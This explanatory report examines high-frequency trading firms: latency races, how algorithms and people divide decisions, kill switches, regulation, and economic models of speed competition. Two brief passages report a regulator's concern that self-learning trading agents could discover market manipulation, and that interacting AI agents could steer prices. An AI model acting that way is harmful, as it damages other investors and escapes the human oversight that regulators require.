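# High-frequency trading firms as automated organizations under competitive selection

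## What high-frequency trading firms do and what selection among firms means

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which computer programs place very large numbers of orders for shares, futures and other financial instruments, and usually hold what they buy only briefly. It emerged in the early to mid-2000s, when technology and new rules were moving share trading onto competing electronic venues. *High-Frequency Trading*, a June 2014 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, cites estimates by the brokerage Rosenblatt Securities that HFT firms carried out as much as two-thirds of US stock trades between 2008 and 2011, and about half by 2014.

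Software makes nearly all of an HFT firm's individual trading decisions, though people build and supervise it. The firm can measure every evening how much money those decisions made or lost. Few other industries have such a long record of automated organizations competing on a result that is so easy to measure. Which organizational traits does competition among HFT firms favor, and how far does the answer apply to other organizations run by AI?

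### An order book, and a price that goes out of date

Modern stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an electronic order book, a list of the prices at which traders currently offer to buy or to sell. Suppose the book for one stock looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 400 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 500 |

All four lines are resting orders, which means their owners have named a price and are waiting. A trade happens only when an incoming order matches one of them. Anyone who wants to buy at once pays $10.02, and anyone who wants to sell at once receives $10.00. The two-cent gap is the spread. Traders call the resting side of a trade passive and the incoming side aggressive. Most exchanges fill orders at the same price in the sequence they arrived, so a place at the front of the queue is valuable in itself.

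Suppose one firm, M, has posted both of the best orders. An investor sells M 200 shares at $10.00, another buys 200 shares from M at $10.02, and M has earned $4 and holds no shares. M then posts the same two orders again. A moment later the price of a stock index future jumps, and on any sensible estimate the stock is now worth $10.06. M's offer to sell at $10.02 is now out of date, or stale. M's computers send a cancellation, while those of three rival firms, which received the same news, send orders to buy at $10.02. The exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs orders, processes these four messages one at a time. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody trades. Otherwise the fastest rival buys 200 shares for four cents less than each is worth and gains $8, and the other two rivals get nothing. M loses $8, as much as it earns by buying and selling 200 shares twice.

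Latency arbitrage is trading against a stale price before the trader who posted it can withdraw it. Latency is the delay between a signal and a firm's response to it. Several firms are in a race when they respond to the same signal within microseconds (millionths of a second) and only the first succeeds. Relative latency, a firm's rank in speed among its rivals, decides the race. A firm that responds in 50 microseconds beats rivals that take 60 but loses to one that takes 40.

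Firms buy speed in several ways. Through colocation, they rent space for their computers beside the exchange's own, which shortens the cable. They also subscribe to each exchange's individual data feed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reviewed both practices in a 2010 public consultation, *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure*. At the time, the consolidated feed that combines prices from all US exchanges ran, on average, up to 10 milliseconds behind, a long time for a firm that can respond in under a tenth of a millisecond.

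### How the firms earn money

Firm M is a market maker. It continuously offers to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. Many exchanges also pay a small rebate to whoever supplied the resting order. The SEC noted that a firm quoting at many prices at once may cancel 90 percent or more of its orders, often within a second of placing them. Critics have called such quotes phantom liquidity, because they may disappear when investors most need them. The example suggests that much of the cancelling happens simply because news has made the quotes stale. Speed helps a market maker withdraw stale quotes and reach the front of the queue when a new price level opens.

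Arbitrage exploits a gap between prices that should agree. The same stock may trade at slightly different prices on two exchanges, or an exchange-traded fund (ETF, a fund whose own shares trade like a stock) may cost more than the shares it holds. The arbitrageur buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, which helps close the gap and leaves little profit for latecomers. Speed matters more when opening these offsetting positions than afterwards, and the SEC observed that firms may hold them for several days or more. Arbitrageurs mostly send incoming orders, often against a market maker's resting orders. Both can profit from the same trade, since the market maker earns the spread and the arbitrageur earns the gap.

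Firms that rely on short-term prediction take a position because they expect the price to move. They may simply judge that a price has strayed from its usual level and will return. In order anticipation, which is more contentious, a program infers from public data that a large investor is buying in small pieces, buys ahead of that investor and sells at the higher price that follows. The inference quickly loses its value because rival programs can read the same data. The SEC also described momentum ignition, in which a firm tries to start the price movement itself with a burst of orders and cancellations. This is illegal when it amounts to manipulation.

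*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) provides direct evidence of how speed affects these strategies. It uses transaction records that identify the traders in 25 large Swedish stocks from January 2010 to December 2014. In the second after a move in index futures, the fastest HFT firms were more likely than other HFT firms to trade shares aggressively in the direction of the move, and less likely to own the resting order on the losing side. The fastest firms therefore tended to do well in both roles of the example above. But only about half of the HFT firms in the study reacted to market events at close to the fastest speeds, so a firm can apparently do this business without trying to be first.

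### Which firms count as HFT firms

In 2010 the SEC declined to define HFT and instead listed five characteristics: very fast programs for generating and sending orders, use of colocation and individual data feeds, very short holding times, many orders cancelled soon after submission, and a position close to zero at the end of the day. In late 2011 an advisory group to the US derivatives regulator drew up a similar list that gave more weight to trading without human direction of each transaction.

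European law went further and set a numerical threshold. The handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority carries over the European definition in its entry *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*. The definition requires infrastructure intended to minimize latency, a system that handles individual orders without human intervention, and a high rate of messages (orders, quotes or cancellations) during the day. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) defines a high rate as an average of at least 2 messages a second in any one instrument, or 4 a second across all instruments on a trading venue. Over Stockholm's trading day of 8 hours and 25 minutes, 2 messages a second comes to about 60,000 messages. Firms apply the test to themselves, and ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, told them to do so at least monthly.

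ESMA had also considered a test that would have captured firms whose median order lifetime was shorter than the median for the whole venue, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II MiFIR series*, a law firm's guide to the legislation. That threshold would have moved as firms became faster. The fixed rate of two messages a second, which is unremarkable for a machine, does not move with the market, and it measures how many messages a firm sends rather than how quickly it reacts.

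These rules also identify a technique that several kinds of organization use. The Congressional Research Service listed independent trading firms such as Virtu and Getco, hedge funds such as Citadel and Renaissance Technologies, and the trading desks of large banks. A bank can close its desk and stay in business, so banks are a poor unit for studying survival in HFT. For questions about survival, an HFT firm here means one that trades mainly its own money with automated systems, at high volume and with short holding times.

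Researchers have to turn such a definition into a list of names. Some sort traders by observed behavior, and others rely on an exchange's classification. Baron and colleagues used self-description: a firm qualified if it belonged to the European Principal Traders Association, a lobby group, or if its own website said that it mainly did fast trading on its own account. They found 25 such firms and kept the 16 that traded at least 10 million Swedish kronor a day (about $1 million) on at least 50 days. The other nine accounted for 0.13 percent of HFT volume, so dropping them barely affects a study of revenue. It matters more for a study of survival, because firms that entered the market and failed are likely to be among the nine. The list may also omit firms that closed before June 2011, a year and a half into the data, because the lobby group did not exist until then. When the researchers sorted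 firms by trading behavior instead, they got nearly the same list, which makes a large omission unlikely.

Jane Street, the best-known trading firm of 2026, only partly fits the definition. Founded in 2000, it trades on more than 200 venues and handles thousands of trades within milliseconds. It also trades directly with clients, including over $900 billion of bonds in 2025, and its page *Made for today's markets* says it manages risk "over longer time periods" to carry out complicated trades. Its page *What we do* adds that "human judgment and insight are critical to how we trade". Both are marketing pages, but press reports also attribute some of the firm's revenue to slower trading and investments. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month in a Decade*, from 2026, reports that the firm's trading revenue of $39.6 billion for 2025 includes gains on long-term investments,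 and that the firm holds stakes in AI companies. IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* partly credits such stakes and medium-frequency strategies for the record first quarter of 2026. Jane Street's growth is therefore weak evidence about what competition in high-frequency trading favors, because outsiders can't tell how much of its revenue came from high-frequency trading.

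### Selection, adaptation and luck

An industry can change through selection, as some firms grow or survive and others shrink or leave. It can also change through adaptation, as existing firms alter what they do.

Suppose an industry has two firms with equal trading volume, one with a latency of 10 microseconds and the other with a latency of 100. The average latency, weighted by volume, is 55 microseconds. If the fast firm's share of volume rises to 70 percent and neither firm changes its equipment, the average falls to 37, entirely because of selection. If the shares instead stay equal and the slow firm buys equipment that cuts its latency to 64 microseconds, the average also falls to 37, but entirely because of adaptation. Since the industry average is the same in both cases, telling them apart requires following individual firms.

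Real data are usually harder to interpret than this. In the Swedish records, the fastest firm's latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. But Baron and colleagues re-ranked the firms every month, so the fastest firm in 2014 may not be the same firm as in 2010. Latency could have fallen because the old leader upgraded or because a new one replaced it. The Stockholm exchange introduced faster colocation services in 2011 and again in 2012, and latencies among the five fastest firms dropped after the 2012 introduction. That drop looks like adaptation, at least in large part.

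Luck is the remaining possibility. Some firms will do better than others in any year even if all are equally good, and anyone who looks only at the winners will find some trait they share. Luck is easier to rule out in HFT than in most industries because its firms make so many separate bets. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports of strategies that make money on only 51 percent of trades. If each trade wins or loses one dollar, and the trades are independent, then *n* trades bring an expected gain of 0.02*n* dollars with a standard deviation (the typical size of the chance variation) of about √*n*. A firm that makes 100 such trades a day expects $2 give or take $10, and comes out ahead on roughly 58 percent of days. With 10,000 trades it expects $200 give or take $100, and comes out ahead on about 98 percent of days. Virtu reported in its share prospectus that it had lost money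 on one day out of 1,238. At a 51 percent success rate, that record would require about 25,000 independent trades a day.

The usual measure of this is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the variability of returns. The median HFT firm in the Swedish study had an annual ratio of 1.61. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a firm with no skill would reach that level in a single year about one time in twenty, so one might expect about one firm in a group of 16 to do so by luck. The odds against a firm sustaining that ratio over five years by chance are several thousand to one.

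The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that positions are independent. Positions that depend on the same event fail together, however many there are. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade, partly from its investment in a single hedge fund and partly from bets on Asian shares. A firm that carries a rare, large risk can have an excellent Sharpe ratio for years before anyone learns whether it was skilled or lucky.

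### What one would have to observe

To show that competition favors a trait, one needs evidence that firms differ in it, that the difference lasts, and that firms with the trait grow more or survive more often than firms without it. If a different firm became the fastest every month, no firm would keep the lead long enough to grow at the expense of the others, and the industry could be highly competitive without selecting for fast firms.

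In the Swedish study, latencies ranged from 42 microseconds near the fast end of the sample to half a second near the slow end, and differences in performance were large and persistent. New entrants were typically slower than established firms, earned less and were more likely to exit. This suggests that speed matters, but entrants also differ from established firms in experience and probably in capital, so slowness may not be what drives them out. The researchers addressed part of this problem by examining the two colocation upgrades. Firms that became relatively faster did better afterwards than firms that became relatively slower. This is good evidence that speed raises trading revenue, meaning gains from trading before operating costs. It doesn't show that speed helps firms grow or survive, because a fast firm may spend its extra revenue on staying fast, or its owners may take the money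 out. The researchers found no sign in the public filings of five HFT firms that higher revenue went with higher costs, which is some reassurance, but from a small sample.

Firms' growth can be measured from their market shares, which are commonly summarized by the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. Four equal firms have an index of 0.25, which converts back to four. If one of them grows to 70 percent of the market and the others keep 10 percent each, the index rises to 0.52, equivalent to fewer than two equal firms. A rising index means that trading is becoming more concentrated, but it doesn't show which trait, if any, the winning firms have in common.

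Selection also works at two levels, on strategies within a firm and on firms themselves. A firm may run many strategies at once, and its managers give more capital to those that earn and shut down those that lose. This can be fast and severe while the list of firms stays the same, and outsiders see a firm that has adapted. For example, after the July loss, a Jane Street partner told staff that the firm had closed a significant portion of its risk in the areas where it had lost money, and that its short-horizon trading seemed more profitable than ever. Selection of firms requires the organization itself to shrink or disappear, along with its habits of hiring, risk control and supervision. A trait of the whole firm, such as a willingness to shut down losing strategies quickly, can spread through an industry only if firms with it outlast the others or the others copy it.

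"Exit" has two meanings in this literature. In a market exit, a firm stops trading a given stock or stops trading on a given venue, but may continue to operate. In a firm exit, the firm closes, fails or becomes part of another. The Congressional Research Service reports both within two paragraphs. It says that a number of HFT firms went out of business in 2012 and that, in separate research, new firms were more likely to exit HFT. All 16 firms in the Swedish sample traded internationally and none had its headquarters in Sweden, so a firm that disappeared from the Swedish records may have been doing well elsewhere. Firm exits don't always indicate failure either, because the number of firms falls by one whether an owner sells at a high price or sells to avoid bankruptcy.

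## Interviews and regulator surveys: what algorithms decide and what people decide

Competition among HFT firms may favor traits of the software, of the people who build it, or of how a firm divides decisions between the two. Trading records can't separate these, because an order looks the same whoever chose the strategy behind it. Most of the evidence on how firms divide decisions comes from sociologists who interviewed and observed traders, and from a regulator that asked firms what their algorithms contain.

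Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh University, has the largest set of interviews. His book *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021) draws on 337 interviews, according to a Cato Institute review. *Material Signals* (MacKenzie 2018) draws on 194, including 54 with founders and current or former employees of HFT firms. He approached traders he had met at industry meetings or read about in the trade press, and they led him to others. He also interviewed the suppliers of their communication links, partly to check what the traders had told him.

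A group in Copenhagen did much of the other fieldwork. For *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) used 189 interviews at 141 institutions, which they and four colleagues conducted between 2017 and 2020. They also studied Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that mainly traded futures at high frequency, through three visits, 23 interviews and 324 pages of internal documents. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) reports 182 interviews, and *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (Borch, 2022) reports 213. These three totals almost certainly overlap, so they amount to one large study. Lange (2016) conducted 82 interviews for *Organizational Ignorance* and observed five HFT firms, for between a few hours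 and six weeks.

The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) supervises the many trading firms in Amsterdam. Its report *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023) presents a survey and follow-up interviews from 2022. The sample included only four major proprietary traders by AFM's count, and AFM warned that it did not represent HFT in general.

These sources support a rough division of labor. The time scales for the slower decisions are approximate.

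| Time scale | Decision | Who or what decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microseconds to seconds | Posting, changing and canceling orders | Software | MacKenzie; AFM |
| Microseconds to seconds | Blocking an order that breaks a limit | Software, using limits that people set | Lange |
| Seconds to minutes | Stopping a whole system | Software for foreseen problems, people for the rest | Min and Borch |
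| Regular, interval varies | Retraining a model | Software calculates; people choose the data and the target | AFM |
| Weeks to months | Launching, enlarging or dropping a strategy | People, using test results | Min and Borch |
| Months to years | Hiring people, buying faster connections | People | Lange; MacKenzie |
| Years | Changing what the firm does | Owners and managers | Min and Borch |

### From a signal to an order

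HFT algorithms act on what traders call signals, patterns in incoming data that help predict a price. MacKenzie identified four kinds widely used in trading US shares: a move in share-index futures, a change in the share's own order book, a change in its order book on another exchange, and a move in a related share. In December 2011 a trader told him responding within five microseconds was adequate. By October 2016 the same trader said the simpler signals required a response in under one microsecond. PERC's review of *Trading at the Speed of Light* mentions a response time of 42 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in 2019, although MacKenzie's source had only heard this about another firm. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, so nobody can take part in these decisions as they happen.

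People can still decide in advance how the software will respond, and AFM's survey is the most informative source on this. A program might, for example, buy a share whenever it expects the price to be higher in one second. In an older design, experienced traders write the prediction rule, such as expecting the price to keep rising if it has risen by more than 1 percent in the past ten seconds. In a newer design, a statistical model makes the prediction from a thousand measurements and learns from past data how much weight to give each. The programmer still writes the instruction to buy when the prediction is "up", and the model does not change it.

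AFM found that 80 to 100 percent of the surveyed firms' algorithms for trading shares and futures included machine learning, mostly in this limited form. The models ranged from simple regression to neural networks and typically used hundreds or thousands of inputs. Many inputs were variations on one idea, such as the imbalance between buy and sell orders over the last one, ten or twenty microseconds. A prediction could lead to only a few fixed actions, which were sending, changing or cancelling an order. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and learns which earn the most, though most expected that it might become promising. AFM worried that a program free to choose its own actions could learn that manipulating the market is profitable.

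Even the limited form moves part of the decision away from people. The firms regularly updated the weights in their models, which can change how an algorithm trades without anyone rewriting its rules. Most were relaxed about this and told AFM that an algorithm should be judged by the orders it sends, regardless of how it arrives at them. AFM replied that if an algorithm appears to disrupt a market, someone has to be able to explain whether it was trading legitimately.

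Tyler Capital had relied entirely on machine learning since 2014, and its system devised the trading strategies itself from data that staff supplied. Min and Borch nonetheless believed that most algorithms at brokers and trading firms still followed instructions written by people. This only partly conflicts with AFM's figure, because an algorithm that combines a learned prediction with a hand-written rule for acting on it fits both descriptions. AFM had also chosen large high-frequency trading firms, which would be expected to use more machine learning than ordinary brokers.

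Automation is also uneven across markets. AFM found that firms trading options used machine learning less to set order prices and more to estimate inputs to those prices, such as volatility. *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday* (2021) describes four weeks spent in 2019 beside seven people who made markets in options at a US proprietary trading firm. The evidence that software makes nearly all individual trading decisions is strong for shares and futures at the fastest firms, but weaker for a firm whose main business is options.

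### Stopping the system

In the firms that Lange visited, a separate team managed risk and capital. It set the range of prices at which an algorithm could send orders, caught typing errors, and chose the loss at which trading would stop. People can take their time over these choices, which software then enforces in microseconds.

Software also makes many of the decisions to stop trading. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, many trading systems stopped automatically. HFT firms check the exchanges' individual data feeds against the slower consolidated feed to detect errors. That afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange's data for several stocks reached the consolidated feed more than 20 seconds late. The feeds no longer matched, so the programs stopped trading, which left fewer buyers in a falling market. US regulators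 concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant role in the crash. Other researchers think the pauses may have mattered a great deal, and Min and Borch agree. Each firm's rule for stopping was sensible, but nobody had planned for all the firms to stop at once.

People still handle problems that nobody foresaw. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables that Tyler Capital used to supervise its trading in Chicago. Trading continued because the firm used colocation, but staff in London learned from an automatic alert that they could no longer watch it closely. The head of trading, working with engineers and the exchange, switched to a slower monitoring tool, judged it inadequate, and used the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders. The cables were working again about twelve hours later. Staff then checked every order, kept a backup network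 running for another twelve hours, and reviewed how they had handled the incident.

The decision took almost 30 minutes, which Min and Borch consider slow. They note that Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They add that Tyler's staff would probably have acted much faster if the trading itself had gone wrong. Yet using the kill switch at all was unusually cautious. Trading firms routinely use it when they are losing money, but Tyler's staff used it only because they could not see well enough what was happening.

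### What the law requires

European law has required testing and supervision of this kind since January 2018. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have effective risk controls, test and monitor its systems, and plan for their failure. Under the more detailed technical standards known as RTS 6, the firm must test an algorithm before using it, and someone designated by senior management must authorize its launch and any substantial update. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately and must review its systems every year.

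In the US, the SEC's 2010 market access rule requires a broker-dealer to check orders before they reach the market, whether it is trading on an exchange itself or giving a trading firm access. The checks must reject orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker-dealer must keep direct and exclusive control over the checks, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

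Both laws make named people responsible for setting the limits within which software acts and for shutting it down, but neither requires a person to approve individual orders. This can change the balance of power inside a firm. Min and Borch cite research on a 2013 German law that required trading firms to label each order with the algorithm that produced it. Compliance officers, who had to make sense of the labels, gained influence and became more involved in daily operations.

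How much protection the rules provide depends heavily on the firm. MiFID II doesn't define "suitable" risk controls or "appropriate" testing, and Min and Borch think a firm could comply formally without making markets much more stable. Tyler Capital did more than the rules required. In late 2018 it hired a US law firm to stage a simulated market disaster, followed by mock litigation over what had gone wrong. Staff had to loosen some of the trading system's controls to produce a serious enough failure. The lawyers called the existing protections "extremely strong", but Tyler Capital still tightened some of its monitoring procedures.

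### Testing, funding and retiring strategies

Firms choose strategies partly by backtesting, which means running a strategy on past market data to see what it would have earned. The firms that Min and Borch interviewed did this routinely and tended to scale up new strategies gradually after launch.

The second step matters because a strategy can do well in a backtest by luck. If a firm tests 1,000 worthless strategies with independent results on one year of data, the best will show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.2 by chance alone, twice that of the median HFT firm in the Swedish study by Baron and colleagues. When the firm then trades that strategy with a little money, its expected profit is zero before costs. Starting small tests the strategy on data that played no part in choosing it and limits the loss if it fails. It also shows whether the strategy's orders get filled, which a backtest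 has to assume.

A complicated model has the same weakness, because with enough inputs it can fit chance patterns in the data that will never recur. *The Virtue of Simplicity* (Hansen, 2020) examines how the analysts who build trading models deal with this problem. They commonly prefer a simpler model unless the complicated one is clearly better. The thousands of inputs reported in AFM's survey suggest that large firms with a lot of data can relax this precaution.

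The broad idea behind a trading strategy can last for decades, but a particular way of exploiting it may soon stop working. Traders have used moves in index futures to predict share prices since the 1990s, and MacKenzie found them still doing so in the 2010s. One trader told him that in the early 2000s it was enough to check whether the buy orders in the order book outweighed the sell orders. That comparison still contains some information, but firms now have to use it in far more sophisticated ways.

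In 2011 and 2012, a few HFT firms built microwave links from Chicago to the share-trading computers in New Jersey. Microwaves travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through glass fiber, which gave these firms an edge in latency arbitrage. MacKenzie cites research showing that trading conditions improved for everyone else when rain or snow interrupted the links. By the end of 2012, other firms could rent microwave capacity or buy data sent over it, so the original advantage lasted two years at most. The effect of bad weather on trading conditions also disappeared.

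Another advantage lasted longer because so few people knew of it. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange often confirmed a firm's trade to that firm a fraction of a second before publishing it to everyone, so the firm could learn from its own trades that futures prices were moving. A trader hinted at this to MacKenzie in October 2011 but then refused to explain. The head start was still one or two milliseconds when *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in 2013.

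Two cases can't establish how long an advantage typically lasts, and they are probably unrepresentative, because outsiders can date an advantage only if it leaves a trace in market data or someone talks about it. The microwave advantage, at least, ended because rivals adapted rather than because they closed.

### Keeping knowledge in

A trading strategy soon becomes unprofitable if rivals can copy it. The fastest strategies are easy to copy because their code has to be short to run quickly, and short code is easy to take to another firm.

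Lange describes two ways that firms organize the development of trading strategies. In the horizontal model, a trader and a group of developers build a strategy together, and all of them can read the whole code. Any of them could also leave with it, so firms used this model mainly for complicated strategies that would be hard to set up elsewhere. In the vertical model, which the fastest firms mostly preferred, developers work for several traders and see only fragments of each strategy. One trader compared this to doing a jigsaw puzzle without the picture. Lange at first suspected that traders who said they didn't know how their own systems worked were hiding something, but a lawyer who advised such firms persuaded her that many of them really didn't know.

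Under the vertical model, developers learn less from each other and the firm accumulates less knowledge. The model may also make failures harder to handle. Tyler Capital's response to the cut cables depended on people from different parts of the firm working out together what had happened, which is harder when nobody knows how the parts fit together. Some of Lange's firms compromised by showing employees more of the code the longer they stayed.

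Contracts were a weaker defense, though most trading firms ask new employees to sign agreements restricting what they may reveal and where they may work next. The heads of trading whom Lange interviewed mostly considered these agreements worthless, because theft is difficult to prove and a rival is already using the idea by the time a firm proves it. Firms can also use pay to keep people, and the vertical model may help the employer do so, since a developer who knows only part of the system has less to offer a rival. This is an inference from how the firms were organized, as Lange's evidence concerns secrecy rather than salaries.

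Even so, knowledge moved between firms, often through job interviews. Lange watched traders ask a candidate which order types his current employer used, how long it held its positions and what colocation services it bought. The traders cared less about strategies than about the hardware, software and exchange fees behind them. One said, "There is no gold – it is all in the implementation". The head of algorithmic trading told Lange that job interviews were the only real way to learn what other firms were doing.

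Hiring is therefore one way for firms to copy each other's practices. Lange's account also suggests that speed and secrecy may lead firms to divide up knowledge, an organizational trait worth testing for. But her evidence comes from five firms, and she did not set out to generalize from them.

### Decisions that take years

People decide whether to invest in speed, and no backtest can tell them whether the investment will pay off. In 2010 Spread Networks opened the fastest fiber-optic cable yet between Chicago and New Jersey. It charged HFT firms $176,000 a month for the best fibers and, according to one of MacKenzie's interviewees, insisted on a five-year contract that they could not cancel, which comes to about $10.6 million. Firms that traded shares on signals from the futures market had little choice, because their rivals would otherwise receive those signals first. Microwave links became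 faster than the cable the following year, when an early customer still had about four years left on its contract.

Managers also decide what kind of firm to run. Tyler Capital began in 2003 and switched entirely to machine learning in 2014, a change led by its chief executive and chief technology officer. Owners of small proprietary firms risk their own money, which Min and Borch regard as a natural incentive to supervise closely. Tyler's software devises its trading strategies, but people decide whether the firm should exist, what it should trade and how much the owners should risk.

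### Newer uses of AI

More recent evidence is broader but less detailed. AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) found that 170 of 323 respondents, or 53 percent, used AI or planned to do so within twelve months. Among proprietary traders, the figure was 72 percent. The earlier survey found machine learning in nearly every algorithm, but it counted algorithms at a few leading firms, whereas the newer one counted firms of all sizes. The lower figures therefore don't show that machine learning has declined.

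Firms' answers also depend on how the question is worded. AFM noted in 2023 that a firm might deny using machine learning in its trading but, when asked more carefully, say that its algorithms rely on prices or volatility estimates from a machine learning model. The 2026 survey used broad international definitions of AI, which cover office tools as well as trading models, so a firm could count as an AI user because its staff summarize documents with a language model, even if its trading program runs on ten-year-old rules.

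Regulators are now preparing for more autonomous software. RegAlert's *Human Involvement and Clear Responsibility Crucial for AI Deployment in Capital Markets* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 statement in which the AFM warns that systems of several interacting AI agents could steer prices by themselves. The AFM wants visible human oversight and clear accountability. Its statement describes a risk and is not evidence that HFT firms have handed their trading to such agents. According to the publisher's summary of Borch's new book, *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), firms now build "semi-independent" models that generate the strategies themselves. The book draws on more than 200 interviews from over a decade of fieldwork, so it is better evidence that such firms exist than of how common they have become.

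### The limits of asking secretive firms

Traders have reasons to present their firms as careful and law-abiding, especially after years of bad press. Min and Borch acknowledge this, and they checked what people at different levels of Tyler Capital told them against internal documents and their own observations. They were convinced that the firm's commitment to safety was genuine. But Tyler had agreed to be named, probably in part because it hoped to set a standard for the industry, and the researchers thought it had gone further than most firms. Their study is therefore good evidence that a firm can make such a commitment, but it is a poor guide to how most firms behave.

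Secrecy limits what the interviews can reveal. MacKenzie did not press his interviewees for the private details they called "secret sauce", so he learned which signals are common knowledge in the industry but much less about what makes one firm better than another. He found many traders through other traders, which made him less likely to interview people with few contacts in the business. Where a firm divides knowledge among its employees, even a candid employee cannot describe all of it.

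The interviews also provide no figures comparing the revenue or survival of firms that adopted the practices described here with those of firms that did not. Tyler Capital may have avoided a disaster by shutting down when it could no longer track its orders, or it may only have given up half a day's trading to less cautious rivals.

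## Economic models of competition for speed

A firm that signs a five-year contract for a faster cable will profit from it only while its rivals are slower. Economists have modeled the return on such investments when every rival faces the same choice, and their models lead to two different predictions for a maturing HFT industry. In the standard account of market making, new firms compete the profits away and investors trade more cheaply. In race models, a firm's profit depends only on how its speed ranks against its rivals', so all the firms could become a hundred times faster without changing the total profit they compete for.

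### Market makers that compete on price

The standard account goes back to Ho and Stoll (1983), who studied dealers that differ in how many shares they already hold. A dealer with too many shares is keen to sell and would accept a lower price than a dealer with none. If the dealers can see each other's holdings, the keenest seller only has to match the lowest price the second-keenest would accept, which is higher than its own minimum. *Price Formation and Equilibrium Liquidity in Fragmented and Centralized Markets* (Biais, 1993) compares this to an open auction, in which the winner pays only what it takes to beat the runner-up.

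Suppose the lowest prices at which three dealers would sell a share are $10.010, $10.012 and $10.015. The market price is then $10.012, and the first dealer earns 0.2 cents more than its lowest price. This margin shrinks as more dealers enter. If their lowest prices fall at random within a range of one cent, the average gap between the two lowest is 0.25 cents with three dealers and 0.1 cents with nine. The dealer with the lowest price also keeps changing, because a dealer that has just sold is less willing to sell again.

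Baron and colleagues point out that several models of HFT incorporate this view. If it is right, the unusual returns of HFT firms and the concentration of revenue in a few of them should both fade as the industry matures.

### The race model

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) starts from the fact that modern exchanges accept orders at any instant and process them one at a time. Even if many firms see the same news simultaneously and respond with identical equipment, the exchange processes one firm's message first. That firm profits from information that everybody had, whereas in older theories a trader profits from knowing something that others don't.

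An example with invented numbers illustrates their equilibrium. Everyone agrees on the value of a stock. Ninety times a day, an investor arrives who wants to buy or sell one share immediately. Ten times a day, public news moves the value up or down by 10 cents. Any firm can pay 9 cents a day for fast equipment. All fast firms are equally fast, so each has the same chance of winning a race. The firms have no other costs.

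One firm, the market maker, offers to buy one share at *h* cents below its value and to sell one share at *h* cents above it. The market maker earns this half-spread from every investor, for a total of 90*h* cents a day.

When news moves the value by 10 cents, one of the two quotes becomes stale, and whoever trades against it gains 10 − *h* cents. The other fast firms all try to make this trade, which traders call sniping, while the market maker tries to cancel the quote. The daily prize, *P*, is the total value of the stale quotes over ten jumps, or 10 × (10 − *h*) cents.

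With *N* fast firms, each wins one race in *N*, so a sniper earns *P*/*N* a day. The market maker cancels in time once in *N* races and loses the rest, so it earns 90*h* − *P*(*N* − 1)/*N*.

Any firm can take either role. If quoting earned more than sniping, a sniper would offer investors a slightly smaller half-spread and take over the quoting. If quoting earned less, the market maker would widen its quotes or give up. In equilibrium, the two roles must earn the same:

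90*h* − *P*(*N* − 1)/*N* = *P*/*N*

Adding the market maker's racing losses to both sides eliminates the number of firms and leaves 90*h* = *P*, or 90*h* = 10 × (10 − *h*). The half-spread is 1 cent and the prize is 90 cents a day.

The number of firms, *N*, affects only how many ways they divide the prize. Each earns 90/*N* cents a day, and new firms enter as long as this covers the 9 cents that speed costs. Ten firms break even, and an eleventh would reduce each firm's revenue to about 8.2 cents. With ten firms, the market maker collects 90 cents from investors, loses 81 to snipers on average, and spends the remaining 9 on its equipment. The nine snipers also earn 9 cents each and spend it the same way, so the firms together spend all 90 cents that investors pay on speed.

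In this version of the model, ten identical firms earn zero profit, and nothing determines which of them makes the market. No firm dominates, and competition has no trait to select because the firms don't differ. Baron and colleagues cite the race models as a reason to expect a concentrated industry, but concentration appears only if some firms are faster than others.

Trading revenue would distinguish the two accounts better than profits would, since entry drives profits toward zero in both. In the standard account, each entrant narrows the spread and so reduces the firms' combined revenue. In the race model, combined revenue is 90 cents however many firms there are. If every firm cuts its latency tenfold, each still wins one race in ten. If the price of speed halves, twenty firms share the 90 cents instead of ten. Combined revenue does rise when there is more news. With twenty jumps a day,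 the half-spread rises to about 1.8 cents and combined revenue to about 164 cents, enough for 18 firms. A test of the race model therefore has to account for price volatility.

As they expected, Budish and colleagues found in US price data that competition had raised the speed a firm needed to catch an arbitrage opportunity but had not made the opportunities smaller or rarer. They estimated that one such trade, between futures on the S&P 500 share index and an ETF that tracks it, was worth about $75 million a year. But this is a single trade, chosen because outsiders can observe it, and it provides little evidence of how much of HFT firms' total revenue comes from races.

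### When one firm is always first

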